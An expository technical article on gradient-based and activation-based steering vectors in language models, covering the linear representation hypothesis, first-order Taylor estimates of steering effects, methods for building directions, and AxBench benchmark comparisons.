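# Gradient-based steering vectors in language models and the limits of first-order approximation

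## What a concept direction is and what its effect means

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, someone adds a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to shift the text towards a concept. The text might become more positive, for example, or the model might refuse more often. Running the model with and without the vector shows the effect of adding it. A gradient can be used to predict this effect with less computation. It gives the rate at which the output starts to change as the vector is added, and multiplying that rate by the size of the vector predicts the total change. This assumes that the output changes in proportion to the size of the vector. The actual response is usually nonlinear, so the prediction can be close, poor, or wrong even about the direction of the change.

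### One next-word prediction

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The cat". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) divides this task into five steps and provides the toy numbers used here. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Cat" might become 1777. A lookup table then turns that number into a vector called the token's embedding, such as [0.41, …, 0.97]. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this vector has 4,096 entries.

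In the third step, the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total is the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual-stream vector at a token, after a given layer, as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. We call this vector h.

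After the last layer the model has to turn h at the final position into a forecast of the next token. It keeps one vector for every token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector, and takes the dot product of h with each. The resulting raw score is that token's logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities that sum to one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write both operations in one line: P(y given x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final vector for the context x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. (Most current models also normalise h just before this step, which the formula leaves out.)

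If the vocabulary had only three words, with logits of 3 for "sleeps", 2 for "jumps" and 1 for "purrs", softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the fifth step, the model picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

### Adding a vector to an activation

Steering interferes with the third step. At a chosen layer, the user replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers run on the altered vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) say in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the intended behaviour does not appear if α is too small, and that the model's performance collapses if α is too large.

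A value of α can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per dimension, among texts of the same class, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A push of length 1 is therefore around ten times the typical spread along one dimension in the Llama model, but only 1 to 2 percent of it in the Gemma model. To make strengths comparable, they scale each push by the length of h. The user also has to choose which token positions receive the push, because adding a vector at one position is a different intervention from adding it at all of them.

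### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

The usual explanation for why adding a vector changes a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed "male to female" vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version in which a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes. If this were exactly right, steering would make one term of the sum larger and leave the others unchanged.

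*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version looks false. The survey lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some transformer models arrange in a circle. Braun similarly considers the hypothesis almost certainly false as a claim about all features, but well supported for some features over a useful range.

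The weak version, by contrast, can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not being one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the texts. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, for example, the result depended on how the feature was defined. Linear classifiers reading the model's activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but the same kind of classifier reached 99% at telling "my" pieces from "yours".

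There is a further ambiguity in what a direction is supposed to do. Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings:

- differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", all lie along one line (the subspace meaning);
- a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can read the concept off (measurement);
- adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves others unchanged (intervention).

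Steering needs the last of these. Park and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, adding the right vector raises the probability of the target concept without changing concepts that can vary independently of it. But the proof covers only the final vector, which is followed only by the unembedding and softmax. Lee and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee the same result in the middle layers, where people usually steer.

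A vector for reading a concept is not automatically a vector for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* using a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A re-expresses every activation h as Ah, a steering vector v has to become Av to represent the same change, while a probe w has to become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same readings. Although both are lists of d numbers, they are different kinds of object, and treating one as the other requires an extra assumption about geometry. In experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The most common way to build v is to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

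### The gradient, the Jacobian and the first-order estimate

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) treats the part of the model above the chosen layer as a function f, which takes the d entries of h and returns V logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian, J, is the V × d matrix of the rates at which each logit changes with a small change in each entry of h. Each row of J is the gradient of one logit. The product Jv gives the rate at which each logit starts to change as h is pushed along v.

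Taylor's theorem turns these rates into a prediction:

f(h + αv) = f(h) + αJv + R(α), so that f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv when R(α) is small.

The term αJv is the first-order estimate of the change. R(α) is the remainder, which is everything the estimate ignores. For a single output F, such as one logit, and provided F is twice differentiable, the remainder has an exact form:

R(α) = ½ α² vᵀH(h + sαv)v, for some s between 0 and 1.

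H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the activation moves. The theorem does not give the value of s, so we can't compute the exact error from the formula, but we can bound it if we know how large the curvature gets along the path. Doubling α doubles the estimate and, if the curvature stays about the same, quadruples the error.

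In a hypothetical example, a logit initially rises by 0.8 per unit of α and has a constant second derivative of −0.1 along v. The first-order estimate of its change is 0.8α, and the true change is 0.8α − 0.05α². At α = 1, the estimate is 0.8 and the true change is 0.75, which is close enough for most purposes. The estimate is 4.0 and the true change 2.75 at α = 5, and they are 8 and 3 at α = 10.

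The true change is the measured effect, the difference between a run with the push and a run without it. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, define it for a single neuron as the change in the correct token's logit when they add an amount δ to the neuron's activation, and they estimate it as the derivative times δ. Their reason for estimating is cost, since exact values would take a separate run for every neuron. The same pairing appears in work on activation patching, where researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) sets the exact effect, F(v) − F(0), beside the derivative at zero, and names the curvature of a finite change as what the derivative misses. (Rounding in the computer's arithmetic adds a numerical error of its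 own, separate from R.)

### Choosing which output to predict

To define the effect of a push, we have to specify which number it should change. The table below lists common choices. The right-hand column shows how each responds in the simplest case, where every logit changes linearly with α.

| Target | Definition | Response if all logits move linearly |
|---|---|---|
| One token's logit | the raw score of token y | straight line |
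| Logit difference | score of token y minus score of token y′ | straight line |
| Probability | softmax of the logits, read at token y | S-curve, or a rise and then a fall |
| Log-probability of a fixed text | sum of log-probabilities over its tokens | curve that never rises above its starting slope |
| KL divergence | distance of the new next-token distribution from the old one | bowl, flat at α = 0 |
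| Score of a generated text | a classifier's rating of what the model writes | jumps, under greedy decoding |

The three-word example shows that a push's effect on a word's logit can differ greatly from its effect on the word's probability. Suppose the push raises the logit of "purrs" by 2 per unit of α and that of "jumps" by 1, and leaves "sleeps" unchanged. The logit of "jumps" rises linearly, so a first-order estimate of it is exact at any strength. The probability of "jumps" rises from 0.24 at α = 0 to 0.33 at α = 1, then falls to 0.24 at α = 2 and 0.12 at α = 3 as "purrs" overtakes it. The gradient of this probability at α = 0 is about 0.14, so the first-order estimate at α = 2 is a gain of 0.28, but the measured effect is zero.

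Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall is the normal case in a simplified model, where the logits are linear in α by construction and each concept is a separate set of vocabulary tokens. Most tokens gain probability up to a peak and then lose it, while only the tokens most strongly tied to the target concept keep gaining probability. The researchers also found this pattern in practical language models, which are more complicated.

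Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so an intervention can raise a token's logit without making the token more likely. Ernst and colleagues switch from the raw logit to a probability-based loss when they refine their interventions, because it discourages inflating many logits at once. A logit difference is a simpler solution because the shared shift cancels, but the result depends on which rival token is chosen.

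KL divergence is a standard measure of how much an intervention disturbs the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) treats it as an alternative to probability and logit difference, and Sadeghi and Becker use it to hold side effects constant on neutral text. But it is a poor target for a first-order estimate. The divergence is zero without a push and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero and the estimate is zero for every v.

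The push's effect on a whole text can be measured in two ways. The first is to fix a response in advance and measure how much more probable the push makes it. *DataDignity* (2026) does this by summing the change in log-probability over the response's tokens (it blends a vector into the activations instead of adding one, but the score works the same way). This score is a smooth function of the activations, so it has a gradient. The second is to let the model write and have a classifier rate the result, which is closer to what users care about. But under greedy decoding, a small push changes nothing until another token becomes more probable than the one the model would have picked, after which the rest of the text may change too. An ordinary gradient does not capture that jump. Results from Azizi and colleagues suggest that the difference between the measures matters. Removing a small component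 from their steering vectors hardly changed scores at the first generated token, but it improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions they tested.

### Three claims that share the word "linear"

People who call steering linear may mean any of three things. They may mean that a concept lies along a line in activation space, so that more of the concept means a position further along the line. They may mean that a small push changes the output in proportion to its size. Or they may mean that the change is still proportional for large pushes, at the strengths people use in practice. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one does not support the others.

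Evidence that a concept lies along a line mostly comes from probes, which show only that the information can be read from the model's activations. Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from its use, which is whether later layers draw on it to produce the output. A model could represent a concept along a line that later layers don't use, in which case a probe would succeed but Jv would be close to zero.

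Wherever the function is differentiable, the effect of a small push is approximately proportional to its size, whether the direction is random or carefully built. An estimate that matches the measured effect at a tiny α is therefore good evidence that the gradient code is correct, but no evidence that v captures a concept. Differentiability alone also doesn't determine how small α must be for the approximation to hold.

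The effect of a large push can only be determined by measuring it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradient estimates were, on average, about twice the exact patching effects and correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27). Ernst and colleagues selected the 16 neurons with the largest predicted benefit on a translation task, but pushing some of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), whether the first-order approximation in attribution patching is adequate remains an open problem.

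Even a proportional response to a large push would not show that a concept lies along a line. At the last step before softmax, ignoring normalisation, every logit is a dot product with h, so adding any vector to h, even a random one, changes the logits in exact proportion to the size of the push. The days of the week lie on a circle rather than a line, but a small push along the circle from Monday towards Tuesday can still have a proportional effect. A push ten times as long continues in a straight line, leaves the circle and ends at a point that doesn't represent any day.

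## Obtaining a direction for a word or concept

To steer a model, the user needs a vector v. The user can get v from activations by running the model on texts with and without the concept, recording h at the chosen layer, and looking for a direction along which the two groups differ. The user can also get v from derivatives by picking an output, such as the logit of one word, and calculating which change in h would raise it. The two methods can give very different vectors for the same concept at the same layer.

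### Directions from activations

The cheapest method needs only one contrasting pair of prompts, such as a sentence about love and the same sentence about hate. The user runs the model on both and subtracts:

v = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻).

This takes two forward passes. But v contains everything that distinguishes the two prompts, including incidental differences in wording. Early work steered with single pairs, and later researchers extended the method by averaging over sets of pairs (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026, *Steering by Influence*).

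The average version is the difference of means:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations over texts with and without the concept. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), each prompt comes with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and v is the mean of the paired differences. Braun points out that this equals the difference between the two class means. So pairing doesn't alter the formula. It improves the data, because both texts in a pair share a prompt, and much of what the prompt contributes cancels.

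When there are no matched negatives, a common fallback is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the texts with the concept, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). If a fraction p of the dataset has the concept, the result is (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which is shorter than the usual vector but points the same way.

Averaging over more texts shrinks accidental differences between the groups, but not systematic ones. If all the texts about medicine are also formal, the vector will include formality however many texts are averaged. Dixon and colleagues add that a few tokens can dominate the average, and that a weak example of the concept counts as much as a strong one. They weight each example by an estimate of how much it contributes to the concept, and report better steering than existing methods that weight all examples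 equally.

The user also has to choose the token at which to record h, and this choice can greatly affect how often steering succeeds. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens. Vectors recorded at the first of these steered about 75% of the fears successfully, while vectors recorded at the third steered only about 10%. For moods, the third token worked better, with 99% success against 73% for the first. The earlier study from which the 512 concepts come had used the third token throughout, which gave 49.3% success overall. Choosing, at each layer, the token that attended most to the words expressing the concept raised success to 78.2%.

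A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same recordings. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and the user then takes w as the steering vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds both a probe and a difference of means from 50 texts with the concept and 50 without.

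The two vectors coincide only in special cases. In the textbook case where both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, with covariance matrix Σ, the best probe is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

The probe gives less weight to directions in which texts vary a lot for other reasons. If the difference of means is (1, 3) and the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 9, the probe's direction w points along (1, 0.33). This is the right direction for telling the groups apart, but a push along w produces little movement along the second coordinate, where texts with the concept lie 3 units further on average.

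Another variant, listed in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), applies principal component analysis to the differences between positive and negative samples and keeps the direction in which those differences vary most. Davarmanesh and colleagues train a more flexible predictor of the concept and extract v from its gradients. Because these gradients come from the predictor rather than the language model, v still describes how the activations of the two groups differ.

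### Directions from gradients

For an output F with gradient g = ∇F(h), the initial rate of change along a push v is g·v. Among pushes of the same length, this is largest when v points the same way as g, so the gradient is the direction of steepest increase. Calculating the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back to the chosen layer. This requires a text and an output that stands for the concept, but no examples of the concept.

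If F is the logit of "cat", the gradient at the final vector is the unembedding vector of "cat" (ignoring normalisation). At an earlier layer, it is that vector multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the layers in between. For a concept broader than one word, F can be the combined probability of a list of words or the score of a classifier. In each case, g is specific to the text used to calculate it. The Jacobian lens, covered later, averages over many texts.

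*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri et al., 2020) used gradients of this kind before steering vectors became common. The method steered GPT-2 using either a word list or a small classifier to define the target. Before generating each token, it took several gradient steps on the attention keys and values cached for earlier positions. It didn't require retraining the language model, but it needed several backward passes per generated token and produced no reusable vector.

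The user can also look for influential directions without naming a concept. If J is the Jacobian between an earlier layer and a later one, its top right singular vector is the push of length 1 at the earlier layer that causes the largest first-order change at the later one. To find it without computing the whole matrix, the user starts with a random v, computes JᵀJv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. On Qwen3 models this converged in about five rounds, or roughly 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers. The method doesn't reveal what the vector does, so the user has to steer with it and read the output, trying both v and −v because the sign is arbitrary.

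MELBO, a related method, searches for the push of a given size that most changes a later layer, without the linear approximation. It has the same drawback. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* notes that MELBO's developers had to search through 32 vectors to find two that produced the behaviour they wanted. In an informal comparison on Qwen3-14B, singular vectors from one prompt shifted answers to multiple-choice questions about as well as MELBO vectors, and both worked better than a CAA vector built from 150 prompts. However, the comparison favoured the singular and MELBO vectors, because each was the best of 12 candidates, chosen by its effect on the evaluation questions. With the CAA vector, the model kept choosing an answer at every strength, while strong pushes along the other vectors often left it without a clear answer.

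The last option is to train v directly. Given a prompt x and a desired response y, the user looks for the vector that makes y most probable:

v = argmax log p(y | x, with h replaced by h + v).

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes this "promotion" version, a "suppression" version that makes an unwanted response less probable, and a mixture of the two. If v starts at 0, the first step of gradient descent follows the ordinary gradient. Each later step uses the gradient at the shifted activation, so the training responds to curvature that a single gradient misses. Every step requires a forward and a backward pass. The main risk is that v overfits its one training example. The paper found that vectors trained on different examples varied widely in effectiveness, and it suggests testing each vector on a few more examples before relying on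 it.

| Method | Formula for v | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair | h(x⁺) − h(x⁻) | two prompts | 2 forward passes |
| Difference of means | μ⁺ − μ⁻ | about 50–75 texts of each kind in recent work | 1 forward pass per text |
| Linear probe | w in σ(w·h + b) | same as above | same, plus fitting a small classifier |
| Gradient | ∇F(h) | one text and a target output | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
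| Singular vector | top right singular vector of J between two layers | one text, no target | about 15 passes |
| Optimised vector | argmax log p(y given x, h + v) | one or a few prompts with desired responses | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step |

### What the two kinds of direction measure

A difference of means describes where activations lie when the concept is present. The calculation stops at the chosen layer, so v may be large in coordinates that later layers do not use. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activation most raises an output, but its calculation involves no texts that contain the concept, so v may lead to activations that no real text produces.

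Suppose that h has two entries, the target logit equals the first entry, and the difference of means for the concept is (1, 3). The logit's gradient is then (1, 0), so a push of length 1 along the gradient raises the logit by 1. A push of length 1 along the difference of means is (1, 3)/√10, or about (0.32, 0.95), and raises the logit by 0.32. Raising the logit by 1 in this direction takes a push of length 3.16, which also moves the second entry by 3.

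For this target and a small push, the gradient is more efficient. Whether it is the better steering vector depends on what the second entry does. If the target is the logit of "purrs", the second entry might encode that the text is about a pet, which affects many later words. A push along the gradient would then make "purrs" more likely without making the text more about cats. Adding the full difference of means moves the average activation of texts without the concept exactly to the average of texts with it. This may also make it safer at high strengths, since the model has processed activations near that point before. However, individual texts may not end up there.

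The two kinds of vector can also be combined, as Kim and colleagues did for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for images of a concept, such as stripes, from those for random images, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. They then took the dot product of this vector and the gradient of a class score, such as "zebra", to estimate whether a small move towards stripes would raise the score. This gives a first-order estimate of the effect of moving along a direction obtained from activations. In the two-dimensional case, the estimate for the full difference of means is (1, 0)·(1, 3) = 1.

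### Why the steepest direction depends on the coordinates

The gradient is the steepest direction only among steps of equal length, and length depends on the coordinates used to write the activation. For example, if an activation has two entries, x and y, we can replace y with y − 3x, and the model will compute the same outputs if the next layer first reverses the change.

In the new coordinates, the difference of means (1, 3) becomes (1, 0), and the old gradient direction (1, 0) becomes (1, −3). The target still equals x, so its gradient is still (1, 0), which is now the direction of the difference of means. With length measured in the new coordinates, a unit push along the difference of means raises the target by 1, and a unit push along the old gradient direction raises it by only 0.32. These two values were reversed in the old coordinates, although the model's behaviour is the same in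 both.

The product of gradient and push hasn't changed either, so the full difference of means raises the target by 1 in both coordinate systems. The same holds for any invertible change of coordinates, because a gradient changes in the same way as a probe's weights, which cancels the change in the push. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show this for gradients averaged over many texts and conclude that only these products are intrinsic to the model. All angles between gradients stay the same only if the change of coordinates is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

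This makes the first-order estimate more robust than the vectors that go into it. It also separates the methods above into two groups. A single-pair difference and a difference of means are differences between activations, so they describe the same change in any coordinates. A gradient and a probe's weights are functions that map a change in activation to a number. Using either as a steering vector requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Adding the gradient directly to h amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product. Because of choices like this, Yao and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a family of hypotheses, whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

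Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as "male or female" and "English or French" can. On a poster about the work, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, they state the condition in one line: the inner product of two concepts' vectors should be zero whenever the concepts are causally separable. They call the result the causal inner product and estimate it at the final layer from the unembedding vectors γ, as

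⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of these vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying a gradient by Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns it into a push.

For example, suppose that the gradient for "male to female" is (1, 0) and the gradient for "English to French" is (1, 1). A push along (1, 0) raises both scores by 1, so the text becomes more French as well as more female. A push along (1, −1) raises the "male to female" score by 1 and leaves the "English to French" score unchanged. An inner product under which the two gradients are at right angles converts (1, 0) into a push along (1, −1).

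We can't tell from the model's predictions whether this inner product is the right one. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adopting it is equivalent to an invertible change of coordinates for contexts and tokens together, and that any such change leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The choice therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as whether separable concepts are at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this evidence is weak because the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not.

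Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, instead measure a push by how much it changes the model's next-token distribution. For a small push δ to the final vector, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately ½ δᵀCδ. C is again a covariance of the unembedding vectors, but with each token weighted by its current probability. The push that raises a probe's reading most for a given KL divergence is in the direction C⁻¹w. Unlike the causal inner product, C differs between texts and changes as the push proceeds, so their method, dual steering, has to keep recomputing the direction.

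If the probe tracks the concept exactly, dual steering provably reaches any achievable level of the concept with the least possible KL divergence from the original distribution. Experiments on Gemma-3-4B included changing verbs to the third person and English to French. Adding a vector directly often shifted probability to unrelated words, such as "to" when the model should have moved from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering preserved the rest of the distribution better. For several concepts, however, directly adding a difference of means between final vectors also avoided most of this unwanted shift, which fits the view that such a difference is already a push and needs no conversion.

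Both proposals concern only the final vector, and Park, Nief and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers to future research. Until researchers settle that geometry, whether v counts as the steepest direction at a middle layer depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

### How the methods compare on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods most directly, using a benchmark of 500 concepts drawn from descriptions of features inside two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tested two layers in each model. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the Gemma model itself wrote 72 ordinary responses as negatives.

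The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method must recognise texts that contain the concept. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers add the vector. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

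| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The figures are averages over the four combinations of model and layer. The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. We would expect this if a probe's weights are good for reading activations but unsuitable for steering them, although the experiment did not isolate that cause. Difference of means also beat sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break activations into many candidate features, winning 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons. Prompting, which asks the model to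 include the concept, scored far higher than both.

AxBench does not test the plain gradient of a logit as a steering vector. It tests two gradient-based methods only for detection, where they did worse than guessing (0.426 and 0.246). The entry closest to a gradient direction is the vector trained by gradient descent, which came last in steering. A reader who saw only this table might conclude that steering vectors should come from activations.

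*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reverses that conclusion. They again trained single vectors to make the desired responses more probable, but varied the strength at random during training and searched much more thoroughly for good training settings, with 72 runs for each combination of method and training objective. The average score on the same four combinations of model and layer rose from 0.026 to 0.65. A new objective called RePS raised it further to 0.72. RePS trains the model to prefer the steered response when the vector is present and the ordinary response when the vector's direction is removed. For the difference of means, the researchers reused the original benchmark's score of 0.239. The poor result in AxBench therefore came largely from how the vector had been trained.

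Larger models gave higher scores, but prompting still outperformed the RePS vectors. On 100 concepts, the vectors scored 1.23 on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model and 1.27 on a 27-billion-parameter one, while prompting scored 1.49 and 1.55.

Later results mostly support the claim that training helps. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring to compare gradient-based optimisation with CAA on six levels of thinking skill from education research. At the "understand" level, gradient-based optimisation scored 0.950 and CAA scored 0.752. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a "shift adapter" for each of the 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma-2 model. The adapters scored 0.867, slightly below LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of additional weights and scored 0.914. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026)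 trained an intervention to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the activations. It reports beating prompting on two of the four combinations, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

The ranking of the weaker methods is less settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, in response to AxBench, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. In AxBench, Wu, Arora and colleagues had attributed part of the autoencoders' low score to poor descriptions of their features.

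Another possible concern is that AxBench's combined score could let a method gain more on the concept than it loses in quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) checked this on 50 concepts by requiring minimum ratings for fluency and for following instructions. The methods ranked in the same order at every threshold that left enough concepts to compare. At a threshold of 1.7 out of 2, no concept passed for all of the methods.

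The choice of concepts is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to steer towards a legal or poetic style. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards particular words and often misses higher-level abstractions. A method of building vectors that reliably makes a model mention apple trees may not be the best one for changing the register of a whole document.

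## Calculating the first-order estimate on one text

Once the user has a vector v, estimating its effect on one text takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a dot product.

### The procedure

The user first fixes the text, the layer, the token positions that will receive the push, and the output F to predict. F has to be a single number, such as the logit of "purrs" minus the logit of "sleeps" after "The cat". For a push at one position, the steps are:

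1. Run the model on the text without the push. Record F and the activation h at the chosen layer and position.
2. Run a backward pass from F to h. This gives the gradient g, which has one entry for each entry of h.
3. Take the dot product g·v. This is the rate at which F starts to change as α rises from zero.
4. Multiply by α. The result, α(g·v), is the estimated change in F.

Suppose h has three entries, g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and v = (2, 1, 0). Then g·v = 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8, and the estimated change at α = 0.5 is 0.4. If F was −1.5 without the push, its predicted value with the push is −1.1. For a different vector, such as (0, 1, 4), the user repeats only the last two steps and gets a rate of 0.2.

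Two mistakes are easy to make here. One is taking the gradient at a different point in the model from where the code adds v. For example, a gradient at a layer's input does not estimate the effect of adding v at that layer's output. The other is forgetting to rescale v to length 1 in step 3 when the code does so before adding it.

Attribution patching uses the same calculation, but its push is the difference δ between a component's activations on two prompts, so it needs a second forward pass to obtain δ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the product of gradient and push as a single line of PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the measured effect minus the estimate, so a positive error means the estimate was too low.

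### What the calculation costs

The gradient g does not depend on v, so after one backward pass the user can estimate the effect of any number of vectors on F with one dot product each. The same pass also gives the gradients at other positions and at the layers it goes through, so the user can compare where to add a vector. A second target, such as the logit of a different word, needs another backward pass.

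A forward-mode product instead carries the push through the layers alongside the ordinary calculation. It returns Jv, which covers every logit but only one direction. If the software supports only backward passes, two of them can produce Jv. The first computes Jᵀu for a placeholder vector u, and the second differentiates (Jᵀu)·v with respect to u. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues use this construction in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) to avoid computing the whole Jacobian.

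The third option is to run the model with the push and measure the effect. The table compares the three options on one text, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Method | 1,000 directions, one target | One direction, all 100,000 logits |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 forward and 100,000 backward passes |
| Forward-mode products | 1,000 products | 1 product |
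| Direct runs | 1,001 forward passes | 2 forward passes |

A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the estimate saves no computation for one vector at one strength, and a direct run gives the exact answer. The estimate becomes worthwhile when there are many vectors or places to compare. It also covers every strength α at once, although it may be accurate only for small ones, while the direct method needs a new run for each α.

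The first-order estimate saves the most computation in attribution patching, where every component of the model is a candidate. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), directly patching k components on n texts takes on the order of nk forward passes, while the estimate takes on the order of n forward and backward passes. *AtP* (2024) notes that k can reach billions in the largest models, which makes a direct run for every component computationally impractical.

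Forward-mode products are useful when a user already has a vector and wants to know how strongly it affects the whole output. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used them to set the strength of a vector that shortens a model's written reasoning. They computed one product, Jv, at each of 50 recorded activations and took the median length as the typical sensitivity. This and a similar calculation for the curvature took a few seconds in total.

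Estimating the effect of every direction on every target requires the full Jacobian. For two activations with 4,096 entries each, this takes 4,096 backward passes or 4,096 forward-mode products, though the software can run many of them in parallel.

### Pushing at every position

If the code adds v at several positions, each position p has its own gradient g_p, and the estimate is the sum

α(g₁·v + g₂·v + … + g_T·v).

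One backward pass computes all of these gradients. If the rate is 0.1 at "The" and 0.8 at "cat", the estimate for pushing both is 0.9α. Positions after the one where the user reads F contribute nothing, because each position in these models depends only on itself and earlier positions.

The sum can grow quickly with the length of the text. A hundred positions that each contribute 0.01 per unit of α add up to 1, so a strength that suits a single position may be far too large for a whole document. Contributions with opposite signs can cancel, making the total small even when the push has a large effect at individual positions.

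The sum also leaves out interactions between positions. An attention block determines how much one position draws on another by multiplying a number computed at the first by a number computed at the second (in practice, these are vectors). Suppose both numbers are 1 and the push raises each by α. Pushing either position alone changes the product from 1 to 1 + α, so each separate estimate is exact. Pushing both changes it to (1 + α)². At α = 1, the product rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3, but the estimate is 2. The missing α² appears only when both positions are pushed, so testing them one at a time would not reveal it.

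Murphy and Brostow use this kind of sum in their steering experiments. They push every position from the 16th onwards in 128-token prompts, so the effects of earlier pushes accumulate at later positions. They then compare the result with a gradient summed over positions in the same way.

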